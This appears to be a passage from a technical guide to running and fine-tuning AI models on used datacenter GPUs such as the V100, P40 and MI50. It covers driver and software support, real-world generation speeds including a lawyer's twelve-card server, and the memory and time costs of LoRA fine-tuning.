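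The card should then run at full load for several hours. Free programs such as gpu-burn multiply large matrices repeatedly and compare the results, so they catch wrong answers as well as crashes. During the test, the buyer should record temperature, clock speed and power. If the temperature climbs and the clock speed falls, the cooling is inadequate. If the card stops being detected under load, it may be short of power or loose in its socket, and the buyer should try another cable or power supply before concluding that the card is faulty. Wrong results at a moderate temperature usually mean the card is faulty.

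Running the intended model for an evening, then restarting the computer several times, both warm and cold, checks for most of the remaining problems. The restarts matter because a load test would not have revealed Molnar's reboot problem.

### What Nvidia has stopped supporting

Nvidia's software for AI has two parts. The driver operates the card, and the CUDA Toolkit contains the compiler and libraries that developers use to build programs for it. Nvidia is ending support for the old cards on a different date for each part, which explains much of the confusion about whether the cards still work.

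The compiler turns a program into machine code for particular GPU generations, which Nvidia numbers by "compute capability". The P100 (6.0) and P40 (6.1) are from the Pascal generation, and the V100 (7.0) is from Volta. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, compiles only for 7.5 and above. Nvidia's *Release Notes* (2025) describe the older generations as "feature-complete" and say that the toolkit's libraries have also dropped support for them.

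Programs built with CUDA 12 or earlier still run. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* lists driver branch 580 as the last for these cards and says NVIDIA will support it until mid-2028. It advises developers who still support these cards to stay on that branch and on CUDA 12.9. The next branch, 590, was released without support for Pascal and Volta, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Bids Farewell To Maxwell, Pascal & Volta GPUs*. Owners whose computers update automatically should lock the driver at 580, because a routine update could leave the card unusable until someone reinstalls the old version.

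Molnar believed that Nvidia had dropped support for Volta cards such as the V100 in driver branch 560, so he installed branch 535 with CUDA 12.2 and stayed on version 6.6 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. However, NVIDIA (2026) lists the V100, P100 and P40 as supported by driver 580.167.08, released on 15 June. The same release notes cover Linux systems with newer kernels than Molnar's. His set-up works, but Nvidia does not require the older driver or kernel for these cards. Nvidia supports its long-term branches for three years, so security fixes for branch 535, which dates from 2023, should have ended in 2026.

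The CUDA version that nvidia-smi displays can also mislead. With driver 580, it shows 13.0 even for a V100. The number indicates which programs the driver can load, not whether a program contains code for the card. *Build device code for Volta, and document the driver floor*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, explains that a CUDA program can carry intermediate code as well as machine code, but that the driver can translate the intermediate code only for GPUs newer than the one it targets. A program built with CUDA 13 therefore contains nothing a V100 can run, and it stops with the message "no kernel image is available for execution on the device" (a kernel here is a small program that runs on the GPU). The fix is to install the CUDA 12 version of the same software, if its developer still offers one.

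Mixing GPU generations can also fail. Nvidia's Linux driver comes with either a closed or an open-source kernel module, the part that loads into the operating system. Pascal and Volta cards work only with the closed module, and the RTX 50 series only with the open one, so a V100 and an RTX 5090 can't normally run in the same Linux system. Molnar's RTX 4080 works with either module.

### PyTorch moves on

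Most AI research code, and many programs for running models, rely on PyTorch, a free software library. Its developers publish ready-made builds for several CUDA versions and have dropped support for old cards from one build after another. According to PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*, version 2.8 dropped Pascal from the CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 builds but restored Volta. Version 2.11 then dropped Volta from the 12.8 build. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that Nvidia had removed Volta support from newer releases of cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, and that PyTorch could not update to those releases while it supported Volta.

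Under the plan in PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*, the same release made a CUDA 13 build the default, which cannot run on any of these cards. Owners had to choose an older build by hand, and only the CUDA 12.6 build still supported Pascal and Volta.

PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) states that version 2.14 is the last with a ready-made build for the P40, P100 or V100. Version 2.15, released on 28 October, uses CUDA 13.2 by default, with 13.4 as the alternative, according to PyTorch (2026). Owners can stay on 2.14, which remains available for download, or compile later versions themselves with CUDA 12.

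Compiling PyTorch should work for some time, because its developers still run an automatic test build with CUDA 12.6 and will notice if a change breaks it. They have not said how long they will continue. Compiling also gets harder as Linux systems adopt newer compilers. Support for the GCC 15 compiler arrived in CUDA 13.0, so someone using CUDA 12 on a recent system may need to install an older compiler first.

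Volunteers offer some ready-made alternatives, such as AUR's *python-pytorch-cuda12.9* (2025), an Arch Linux package that restores support for Pascal and Volta. Its only maintainer last updated it in February 2026, when it contained PyTorch 2.10, so an owner is better off with the official 2.14.

### AMD and the MI50

AMD dropped the MI50 earlier. In ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, the card's chip has the code name gfx906. AMD moved gfx906 to maintenance with ROCm 5.7 in 2023. It stopped adding features for the chip and planned the last fixes for the second quarter of 2024.

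ROCm kept working on the MI50 after that because AMD's packages still contained code for it. In 2025, with version 6.4, AMD left gfx906 out of its package of rocBLAS, the library that multiplies matrices. Programs that need the library then stop at start-up with an error about a missing gfx906 file. Many owners copy the missing files from an older ROCm release or from a Linux distribution that still compiles them. This often works, but AMD does not test the combination, and any update can break it.

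AMD's current guide, *llama.cpp inference on ROCm*, covers ROCm 7.14 and 10.0 and applies only to GPUs that ROCm supports. It directs readers to a community project with ready-made builds. The oldest server card those builds support is the MI100, the MI50's successor.

Llama.cpp still runs on the MI50, as wtarreau's tests from late 2025 show. It can also run without ROCm by using Vulkan, a general graphics interface that the open-source AMD driver provides. Vulkan is the simplest option for a beginner, although it often processes prompts more slowly than ROCm.

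Volunteers have gone further by making forks, which are modified copies of a program. One, llama.cpp-gfx906, adds GPU kernels tuned for the chip. Another, vllm-gfx906, uses an altered copy of Triton, a compiler that vLLM relies on, to run vLLM on a card that vLLM's developers never supported. Forks like these depend on very few people, who have to carry over the changes each time the original program gains support for a new model. If they lose interest, the fork stops getting updates.

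### Which programs still run on which card

Llama.cpp is the safest choice for all the old cards. It does not depend on PyTorch, and its source code has separate build targets for the P40's 8-bit instructions and the V100's tensor cores. The owner usually has to compile it, because the project publishes no CUDA builds for Linux, according to *llama.cpp CUDA build for Turing (SM75 / Tesla T4)*. Compiling took about 40 minutes on a cloud machine with two virtual processors. *llama.cpp cuda*, a community project, offers builds made with CUDA 12.8. Its introduction gives a minimum compute capability of 7.5, which would exclude the P40 and V100, but its detailed list includes both, so an owner should test a build before relying on it.

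Developers who package llama.cpp inside other programs can accidentally leave out support for old cards. This happened to Pascal cards in Docker Model Runner, a tool for running models in containers. lohitkolluri (2026) explained in *fix(cuda): add Pascal GPU architecture support to llama.cpp build* that the default settings with CUDA 12.9 and later omit GPUs with a compute capability below 7.5. Docker accepted the fix on 1 July 2026. Without it, the program ran the model on the CPU instead of crashing, and the only signs were a line in the log and a very slow answer.

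Ollama, a popular program for installing and running local models, officially supports the P40, P100 and V100. Its documentation asks for driver 550 or newer, and 570 or newer for Pascal cards. Another copy of the page, Ollama's *Hardware support*, gives 531, but driver branch 580 meets all of these requirements. Even with official support, a particular package may not work. *running ollama with older gpus on cachyos* describes an installation of Ollama 0.17.4 whose CUDA library supported only compute capability 7.5 and above. According to the log, Ollama found the owner's Pascal cards and then filtered them out. Ollama's developers have stopped compiling for gfx906, the MI50's architecture, according to Ollama's *GPU*.

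vLLM, which small companies and university groups often choose for serving many users at once, is the hardest to keep running. Its official hardware requirements have long excluded Pascal cards, though volunteers have published patched builds. It has supported the V100, but each release requires a particular version of PyTorch, and an ordinary installation now installs a CUDA 13 build of PyTorch that the V100 can't use. V100 owners therefore have to stay on an older release or compile both vLLM and PyTorch.

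| Card | Maker's driver support | Newest ready-made PyTorch | llama.cpp | Ollama | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40, P100 | Until mid-2028 | 2.14 | Yes, built with CUDA 12 | Yes, but check the package | Patched builds only |
| V100 | Until mid-2028 | 2.14 | Yes, built with CUDA 12 | Yes, but check the package | Older releases, or compile |
| MI50 | Maintenance was due to end in 2024 | Older ROCm builds | Yes, through patched ROCm or Vulkan | Dropped from the ROCm build | Community fork |
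| A100 | Current | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What frozen support costs over time

When a maker stops supporting a card, the card runs as fast as before but misses the improvements that newer cards receive, so it falls further behind with each software release. Most of the main improvements in PyTorch 2.15, such as faster four-bit text generation on Nvidia's newest GPUs, are for recent hardware.

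A feature works on an old card only if someone writes a kernel for it, and missing kernels matter most with long documents. FlashAttention 2, a widely used method, calculates attention in small blocks so that the card never has to store a very large intermediate table. Its standard version needs an A100 or newer. *V100MAXXING* reports having to turn it off in one program and finding that a claimed workaround in vLLM did not appear to work without changes. Llama.cpp has its own version that runs on the V100.

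New models also become usable later on these cards. Molnar had to compile a newer version of llama.cpp to run Qwen 3.6, because the packaged version did not yet support the model's method of predicting several tokens at once. Owners of new GPUs sometimes have to do the same, but on his card this will work only as long as llama.cpp still compiles with CUDA 12. A V100 owner is already worse off with a model whose code requires PyTorch 2.15.

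Developers drop old cards partly because supporting them takes work that few users need. NVIDIA stopped testing its PyTorch packages on Pascal in mid-2023, two years before CUDA 13. The software company Modular moved its AI tools to CUDA 13 to reach new hardware. Users now have to turn on support for older cards, as Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX* explains. Volunteer projects may support the V100 longer than the P40, since PyTorch's developers describe the V100 as the most widely deployed of the cards they are dropping.

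A P40, P100 or V100 bought at the end of 2026 has about eighteen months of driver fixes left. After that, Nvidia will not fix newly discovered security flaws. Many driver flaws can be exploited only by someone who can already run a program on the machine, so the danger is modest for one person at home and greater for a university server with many accounts. The old driver may also not work with later Linux kernels. The owner would then have to keep an old kernel, which would eventually stop getting security fixes too.

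Owners can prepare by saving copies of driver 580, the CUDA 12 toolkit, PyTorch 2.14 and a working version of their model program. A computer that stays off the public internet and runs only trusted software could keep running its existing models with those copies for years. An office that must install security updates to satisfy a client or an insurer should plan to retire the card in mid-2028.

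## Running open-weight models on old cards

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a card can generate text. Hobbyists and at least one law office have published speeds that show how close machines with one to twelve retired cards come to that limit. Nearly all of these machines generate text faster than a person can read it, but they are much slower at processing long prompts. Some of the published speeds come from conditions that a single user will rarely see.

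### One old card beside a gaming GPU

Molnar's computer, which has a 16 GB V100 and an RTX 4080, is a good test of the bandwidth limit because he published the size of his model file. He ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a dense model, from a 19 GB file and had llama.cpp put half of it on each card. The cards work in turn, so their reading times add up. The RTX 4080 reads 736 GB per second, so it takes 12.9 milliseconds to read its 9.5 GB. The V100 reads 900 GB per second and takes 10.6 milliseconds. Each token therefore takes at least 23.5 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 43 tokens per second.

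Molnar measured 32, or three quarters of the limit. The remaining time probably goes to arithmetic, reading the attention cache and passing results between the cards. Three quarters is a good result for a mismatched pair, since wtarreau's single MI50 reached less than half of its limit with a dense model. The V100 doesn't slow the newer card down here, because it reads memory faster.

### Three, four and eight cards

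Downing reports that the $1,042 machine with three V100s generates about 100 tokens per second with Qwen 3.6 35B. That is three times Molnar's speed, mostly because Qwen 3.6 35B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The extra cards mainly provide enough memory to hold the model. The machine was also faster than the $5,399 Mac Studio at long contexts. A likely reason is that the V100 has faster memory than the Mac, which reads only 614 GB per second.

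Tokenfeed's *A lawyer built a 12 GPU cluster to draft his own replacement*, a short summary of a builder's post, gives speeds for several models on four 32 GB V100s. Dense models of 27 to 32 billion parameters ran at 20 to 28 tokens per second, below the 40 that the builder considered usable. Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached 113. The largest model, Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time. It ran at 50 tokens per second, about twice as fast as the dense models, and kept that speed with 25,000 tokens of context.

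The 285 tokens per second that Downing reports for the $3,500 machine is probably the combined speed of several answers, or a peak on very predictable text. That machine also has four 32 GB V100s and runs the dense Qwen 3.8 27B, but 285 exceeds the cards' bandwidth limit and is at least ten times what the lawyer got from the same number of cards with models of similar size. Its connections are also slower. The owner attached the cards to a Lenovo mini PC with external cables, and had to replace the PC's firmware because the original had room for only two 32 GB cards.

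Combined speed is still useful to a team. *Putting legacy V100s to work with modern AI agents for documentation* describes a company department that could not get newer GPUs but found four idle 16 GB V100s. The staff could run one large model across all 64 GB or divide the work among the cards. They chose Qwen 3.5 27B to help write documentation.

Eight 32 GB MI50s hold 256 GB, enough for much larger models. At 4.5 bits per parameter, MiniMax's M2, with 230 billion parameters, takes about 129 GB, and GLM-4.7, with 355 billion, takes about 200 GB. M2 uses 10 billion parameters per token and GLM-4.7 uses 32 billion. If the cards work one at a time, memory bandwidth limits M2 to about 182 tokens per second and GLM-4.7 to about 57.

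Real speeds would be far lower. In wtarreau's tests, MI50s reached a little under half of the limit with a dense model but only about a tenth with a large mixture-of-experts model. At those fractions of the limit, an owner could expect roughly 18 to 80 tokens per second from M2 and 6 to 26 from GLM-4.7. For comparison, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* reports that four RTX 4090s generated 72 tokens per second with a 230-billion-parameter model at about three bits. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer with 128 GB of memory, generated 24 with the same model. Eight MI50s might therefore match or beat a DGX Spark. The eight cards alone would cost €3,000 to €3,600 at late-2025 prices and are rated at 2,400 watts combined.

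### Drafting several tokens at once

When a card generates a single answer, it spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, and speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity this leaves idle. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. The card therefore reads the main model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. The main model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. Because the main model checks every token, drafting speeds up the answer without making it worse.

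The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each guess is right with probability a, and the draft contains k tokens, then on average:

Tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With five guesses, the model produces about 3.7 tokens per pass if each guess is 80% likely to be right, and about two if each is 50% likely. Drafting helps more with code than with ordinary prose because code contains many predictable brackets, names and repeated lines.

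The real gain is smaller, partly because making and checking the guesses takes time. Mixture-of-experts models lose more of the gain because tokens checked together may need different experts, so the card has to read more parameters than it would for a single token. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open-weight model, drafts five tokens at once and picks six of each layer's 384 experts for each token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

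Molnar's model can also draft tokens. His 32 tokens per second is the speed without drafting, and he expects 50 to 60 when drafting works well. That speed is plausible for code, but he presents it as a possibility, not a measured average.

### A law office with twelve V100s

The largest of these machines belongs to Nick Mermiges, a trial lawyer in South Carolina and founder of PLI Labs (HardverFokusz.hu, *Brutális AI-szervert épített egy amerikai ügyvéd*, 2026). He wanted AI to help with legal work without letting case files leave the office. Lawyers elsewhere have the same concern. The CCBE, the council of European bar associations, calls lawyers "custodians of client data" in its *technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) and says they need to recognize which technologies they should not use. American lawyers answer to state bars but have a similar duty of confidentiality.

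Mermiges seems to have spent much of 2026 on the project. AI Productivity's *A Lawyer Built a 10-GPU AI Server to Automate His Law Firm* describes a solo lawyer in South Carolina who wants to use his ten V100s to review documents, draft routine letters and organize case files. He admitted that he had "probably wasted more time than I gained." By June, the lawyer in the Tokenfeed summary had twelve V100s and a second machine with six more. He had also switched from vLLM to llama.cpp because newer quantization methods lacked code for the V100. Neither summary names the lawyer, but the details suggest that both describe Mermiges. If so, he had months of practice before he rebuilt the server that made the news in November, and a beginner probably could not copy it quickly.

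The November version began with eight 32 GB V100s on two boards, which cost about $2,400 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs*. NVLink connects the four cards on each board, but the boards communicate only over slower PCIe, as PC Format's *Prawnik zbudował prywatny serwer AI z ośmioma procesorami graficznymi Nvidia V100* (2026) explains. The server runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a context of up to 524,000 tokens, or roughly 1,300 to 1,600 double-spaced pages of English.

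He needed more cards because of the model's size. According to vLLM, its main network has 552 billion parameters, and a separate lookup memory called Engram has another 196 billion. At two bits per parameter, the main network takes at least 138 GB and fits easily in the eight cards' 256 GB, but at four bits it takes 276 GB, which is too much. Mermiges uses NVFP4, an Nvidia four-bit format that also stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so the total is about 310 GB. Twelve cards have 384 GB, which leaves space for the cache. The lookup memory can stay in the computer's main memory because the model reads only a little of it for each token.

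He reached full four-bit precision in two steps. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* describes the first, and Downing's (2026) *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes the second.

| Reported | GPUs | Precision of the experts | Tokens per second on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2026 | 8 V100s | Mostly 2-bit | 160–215 |
| 14 November 2026 | 8 V100s and an RTX 3090 | 4-bit for about 80% of the work | 150–180 |
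| 20 November 2026 | 12 V100s | 4-bit for all | Up to 184 |

At the second stage, the server wrote legal prose more slowly, at 86 to 106 tokens per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu. This figure is more relevant to a law office. The gap between prose and code strongly suggests that the server drafts tokens, because the type of text would hardly affect the speed otherwise. The bandwidth limit also supports this. The model uses 16 billion parameters for each token, or about 9 GB at this precision, so V100s working in turn could write at most 100 tokens per second. To reach 184, the server has to draft tokens, have several cards read at the same time, or both.

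Higher precision brought the compressed model closer to the original. HardverFokusz.hu reports that its KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, fell to 0.079 nats. If Mermiges compared it with the released model, the compressed model gives the original's choices, on a geometric average, about 92% of the probability the original gives them. This difference is small, but KL divergence does not measure whether a draft cites real cases or applies the right law. Mermiges has built workflows and checks around the model to verify that.

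Mermiges still needs outside AI services for much of his AI work. He estimates that 50% to 60% of that work no longer needs frontier models. He also used Anthropic's Claude Code and Opus 5.5 to build the server's software. The client files stay private only if he keeps them out of the work he sends to outside services.

Power caused much of the trouble. Eight V100s can draw 2,400 watts, more than an ordinary American office circuit can supply, so he ran the server from two circuits. One power connector burned, and he traced a series of crashes to a bad power supply.

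Three four-card boards at $2,400 each account for $7,200 of the $9,450, leaving $2,250 for everything else. The upgraded server also has 1 TB of main memory and an RTX 3090, which alone sells for $700 or more. Someone starting at the end of 2026 would therefore probably pay more than he did.

According to Downing, Mermiges says his server answers a single request faster than linked DGX Sparks do in published results, and at half the price of three. The price claim holds at the October 2026 price of roughly $6,950 given in IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark*, which puts three at about $20,850. At February's price of $4,699 per Spark, the server would have cost two thirds as much as three. Mermiges, who owns two Sparks himself, put months of work into the server, which the comparison leaves out. A Spark is also quiet, new and still supported by its maker.

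Current data-center hardware is still much faster. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports 848 tokens per second for one session on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Twelve V100s reach a little over a fifth of that speed, which is plenty for one lawyer.

### Why long prompts are slow

Old server cards generate text at competitive speeds because their memory is still fast by the standards of gaming cards. They are less competitive at processing prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed, and that has improved much more than memory speed since 2017. Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prompt processing, because it works by guessing upcoming tokens and the prompt's tokens are already known.

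Molnar's machine processes 133 to 160 prompt tokens per second. With a 10,000-token document and a 500-token answer, he would wait 63 to 75 seconds for the first word and another 16 seconds for the rest. The V100's tensor cores could in theory process about 2,000 prompt tokens per second with a model of this size, more than ten times his machine's speed. The program has to unpack the compressed parameters before the tensor cores can use them, and the two cards work one at a time. A short test prompt would also lower the measured rate. Better software might recover part of the difference.

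Newer machines can be stronger at processing prompts than at generating text. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (official FP8) running across 2x DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user measured about 1,200 tokens per second for processing prompts and 34 to 38 for generating text. The pair of Sparks generates text about as fast as Molnar's computer but processes prompts roughly eight times faster. The comparison is loose, because the Sparks ran a mixture-of-experts model that needs less arithmetic per token.

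The wait also grows faster than the document. Each token needs the same amount of computation with the model's parameters, but the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length of a short prompt roughly doubles the wait, but a user reports in *DeepSeek v4 Flash (Aiden Recipe from Reddit)*, another thread on the same forum, that doubling a very long one can nearly quadruple it.

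Slow prompt reading affects coding agents most. An agent is a program that lets the model read files, run commands and correct its own work, and it may call the model dozens of times for one task. Each call includes the instructions, the files and everything that has happened so far. If that comes to 30,000 tokens, a machine that reads 150 tokens per second needs 200 seconds before it can write anything. Repeating this for 20 calls would take more than an hour.

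Caching avoids most of the repetition, because the program keeps the keys and values from the previous call and processes only the new text. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, which replays real coding sessions, finds that most of each request comes from the cache. If an agent adds a 2,000-token file to a cached conversation, the same machine needs about 13 seconds to read it. But the cache is valid only up to the first change in the text. An agent that puts the current time at the top of each prompt, or shortens its history to save space, makes the machine reread everything after the change.

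Even so, some builders choose V100s for this work. *Datacentre under the desk* prices a single tested card at AU$720 and a linked pair at AU$1,550, and recommends them for coding agents because all the code stays on the owner's machine. Its author runs a different build of llama.cpp for each of two models because much current advice on quantization assumes features that the V100 lacks.

With long documents, caching helps only from the second question onward. Molnar's machine would take at least 10 to 13 minutes to read a 100,000-token case file the first time. An office could load its files overnight and ask questions in the morning, but the machine would be too slow for someone who needs an answer during a phone call.

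The choice of model can reduce the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads, half as many as for each token it writes. Not counting the comparisons between tokens, it needs less than a third of the arithmetic that a dense 27-billion-parameter model needs to read the same document. Mermiges's choice of model is therefore sensible for legal files, even though the model needs twelve cards. Downing reports that the twelve-card version starts answering questions about long documents in about half the time.

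### How to judge a speed claim

Speed can be measured for one answer or added up across many answers produced at once, and the program that is faster by one measure may be slower by the other. Helix's *What's inside the Sovereign Server* compares programs running the same model on eight current Nvidia GPUs. One generated 46.6 tokens per second for a single user and 122 in total, while another generated 39.1 for a single user and 653 in total. The first is slightly better for a person working alone, but the second is far better for an office. Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing* reports 5,856 tokens per second on four data-center GPUs with 2,048 simultaneous requests, or about three per request.

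Context length matters almost as much. Lon.TV's V100 lost at least a third of its speed when its context was mostly full, so a test with a one-line prompt shows a card at its best. A buyer who plans to work with reports should look for a test at 30,000 tokens or more and check the time to the first token as well as the writing speed.

A speed quoted as "up to" some figure is usually a peak. The headline speed for Mermiges's first version was 215 tokens per second, the top of his 160 to 215 range for code. Averages can also hide large variations in speed. In the forum test of two DGX Sparks, the writing speed with about 8,000 tokens already in the conversation averaged 29 tokens per second, plus or minus 15, with a peak of 42, so a user might see the text pause and then speed up.

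Results can also depend on where they are measured and which software runs the model. A tester in the forum thread *Optimizing DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single NVIDIA GB10/GX10 with DSpark speculative decoding* measured a gain of 52.8% inside the program but only 28% for the person using it. In *2x GH200 for LLM inference, Part 2*, an engineer found llama.cpp five times slower than vLLM with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same two GPUs. He lists his test conditions (8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers and one request at a time), so others can repeat the test or see that it doesn't match their own work.

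Speed claims that name a model but not the number of bits it was quantized to deserve particular suspicion, because using fewer bits makes a model faster but its answers worse. Mermiges's server was fastest at two bits, and he gave up some of that speed for better answers.

Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) is a company's demonstration of its own product, but it gives enough detail to check. The company ran the model at its released precision on one gaming card, with 468 GiB of the model in main memory. The machine wrote 6,862 tokens in 91.6 seconds, including 4.5 seconds before the first token. This matches the company's stated speeds of 75 tokens per second overall and 79 after the first token. The test was a single request with a short prompt, and the output was code for a drawing, which suits drafting. It still shows that a server with one modern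 GPU and a lot of memory can run this model at over 40% of the twelve V100s' best speed without reducing its precision. Whether it would cost less depends mainly on the price of the memory.

Finally, the published machines are mostly successes. People whose cards overheated or never started have less reason to post, and news sites pick the most striking results. Downing wrote all five of the Tom's Hardware articles on these V100 machines between 9 and 23 November 2026, and three of them follow the same lawyer. These articles show what a skilled or very persistent owner can achieve. An ordinary buyer can plan more safely around the lawyer's 20 to 28 tokens per second with dense models and Molnar's minute-long wait for a 10,000-token document.

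## Fine-tuning and training on old cards

An old card that generates text quickly can still be slow at fine-tuning, because training, like prefill, depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Training also takes more memory than inference. A 32 GB V100 is fast enough and has enough memory to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model in an afternoon, but training a competitive model from scratch would take years, even on more than a hundred V100s.

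### What has to fit in memory

In each training step, the card runs some examples through the model and measures how wrong its predictions are, which gives a number called the loss. It then works backward through the layers to find each parameter's gradient, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer, usually a version of a method called Adam, uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them and typically needs 16 bytes per parameter:

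- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, because rounding would erase many small changes to a 16-bit number
- 8 bytes for Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square

An 8-billion-parameter (8B) model therefore needs 128 GB, and a 27B model needs 432 GB. Activations take additional memory. These are intermediate results from the forward pass that the card reuses in the backward pass, and they grow with the length and number of the examples.

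LoRA avoids most of this cost by leaving the model's own parameters fixed. Beside a large matrix W, it adds two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the layer calculates:

Output = Wx + (α ÷ r) × BAx

Here x is the layer's input, r is the width of the narrow matrices, and α sets how strongly they affect the result. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Only A and B need gradients and optimizer data. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained 42 million added parameters for a model with 7.24 billion. At 16 bytes each, the added parameters take about 0.7 GB.

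QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the fixed parameters in four bits. The table compares the calculated totals with the official minimums for Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning program.

| Model and method | Calculated, without activations | Unsloth's minimum | Smallest of 16, 24, 32 and 128 GB that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, QLoRA | 5 GB | 6 GB | 16 GB |
| 8B, LoRA | 17 GB | 22 GB | 24 GB, with short examples |
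| 8B, full | 128 GB | Not given | 128 GB, with a compressed optimizer |
| 27B, QLoRA | 15 GB | 22 GB | 24 GB, with short examples |
| 27B, LoRA | 55 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| 27B, full | 432 GB | Not given | None |

The compressed optimizer stores each of Adam's averages in one byte, which reduces the total for an 8B model to 80 GB. Getting 128 GB takes four 32 GB cards or eight 16 GB cards, so the software has to divide the data among them. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project that adapted a Llama model to statistics, used a method called ZeRO for this.

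Unsloth's minimum memory figures are tight. Hosen's quantized 7B model alone took 5.5 GB, more than the 5 GB Unsloth gives for the whole fine-tuning job. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* lists just over 36 GB for LoRA on a 27B model, but the 16-bit parameters alone take 54 GB, so the 64 GB in the table is safer.

Most programs can save memory by storing only a few activations and recalculating the rest during the backward pass. For an 8B model with 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, storing one set of activations per layer takes about 0.5 GB for 2,048 tokens, while storing them all would take many times more.

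### How long one job takes

Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Suppose the training data contains 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass through it with an 8B model takes:

6 × 8×10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8×10¹⁷ FLOP

The SXM2 version of the V100 peaks at 125 TFLOPS. At a quarter of that, the job takes 4.3 hours. A P40, which has to use 32-bit arithmetic, peaks at about 12 TFLOPS. Its simpler circuits are easier to keep busy, so half of the peak is a fair assumption, and the job takes about 23 hours. At a quarter, it would take nearly two days.

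Recalculating activations repeats the forward pass and adds two operations per parameter, which raises the times to 5.7 hours on the V100 and 30 hours on the P40. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) reports that recalculation doubled the computing time on a gaming card. That run also used smaller batches, which slow a GPU down, so recalculation probably caused only part of the increase.

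These times are for full fine-tuning, which doesn't fit in one V100's memory. LoRA doesn't calculate gradients for the fixed parameters, so it needs about four operations instead of six. Recalculating activations brings the total back to six, so the 4.3 hours also apply to a LoRA job that does this, which a 32 GB V100 can run. On a 16 GB V100, an 8B model fits only with QLoRA, which takes extra time to unpack the four-bit parameters. Google Cloud's *LoRA and QLoRA recommendations for LLMs* describes LoRA as about 66% faster than QLoRA, so the QLoRA job would take about seven hours.

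Fine-tuning can run at less than a quarter of a card's peak. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured at most 628 tokens per second with a 1.5B model on an RTX 4060, a small gaming card. That is about 6 trillion operations per second, between a tenth and a fifth of the card's peak. GPUs run inefficiently with small models and batches of one or two examples. At a tenth of its peak, the V100 would need almost 11 hours for the 8B job.

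### Number formats and missing kernels

Most current training recipes assume bfloat16. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.8-27B*, for example, uses it for full fine-tuning on eight GPUs. The V100 has to use the older 16-bit format, FP16, which rounds numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero. Many gradients are that small, and training does not adjust a parameter whose gradient is zero.

Loss scaling solves most of this problem. The program multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 65,536, before the backward pass. Every gradient grows by the same factor, and the program divides the gradients by that factor before updating the parameters. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in the first layer became zero without scaling, and over a third still did with a factor of 65,536. Training programs therefore adjust the factor as they go, raising it after a run of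 successful steps and lowering it when a gradient becomes too large for the format.

PyTorch includes loss scaling, so the owner has little to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that selecting FP16 in Hugging Face's training program turns on loss scaling. But it does not prevent overflow in the forward pass, which can turn the loss into "not a number" (NaN) and ruin the run. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of LoRA on A100s, every FP16 run of one 1.4B model in one set of experiments ended with NaN losses. A V100 owner should try a model for a few hundred steps before starting a long job.

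Attention is also a problem on the V100, because FlashAttention-2 multiplies blocks of numbers in shapes that the card's tensor cores don't support (*SparkAttention*, 2025). Ordinary attention stores its full table of token pairs, which takes about 1.1 GB per layer for an example of 4,096 tokens with 32 attention heads. *SparkAttention* provides a training kernel for the V100, but an owner would probably have to build it into the training program. PyTorch also has a slower memory-saving routine that runs on older cards.

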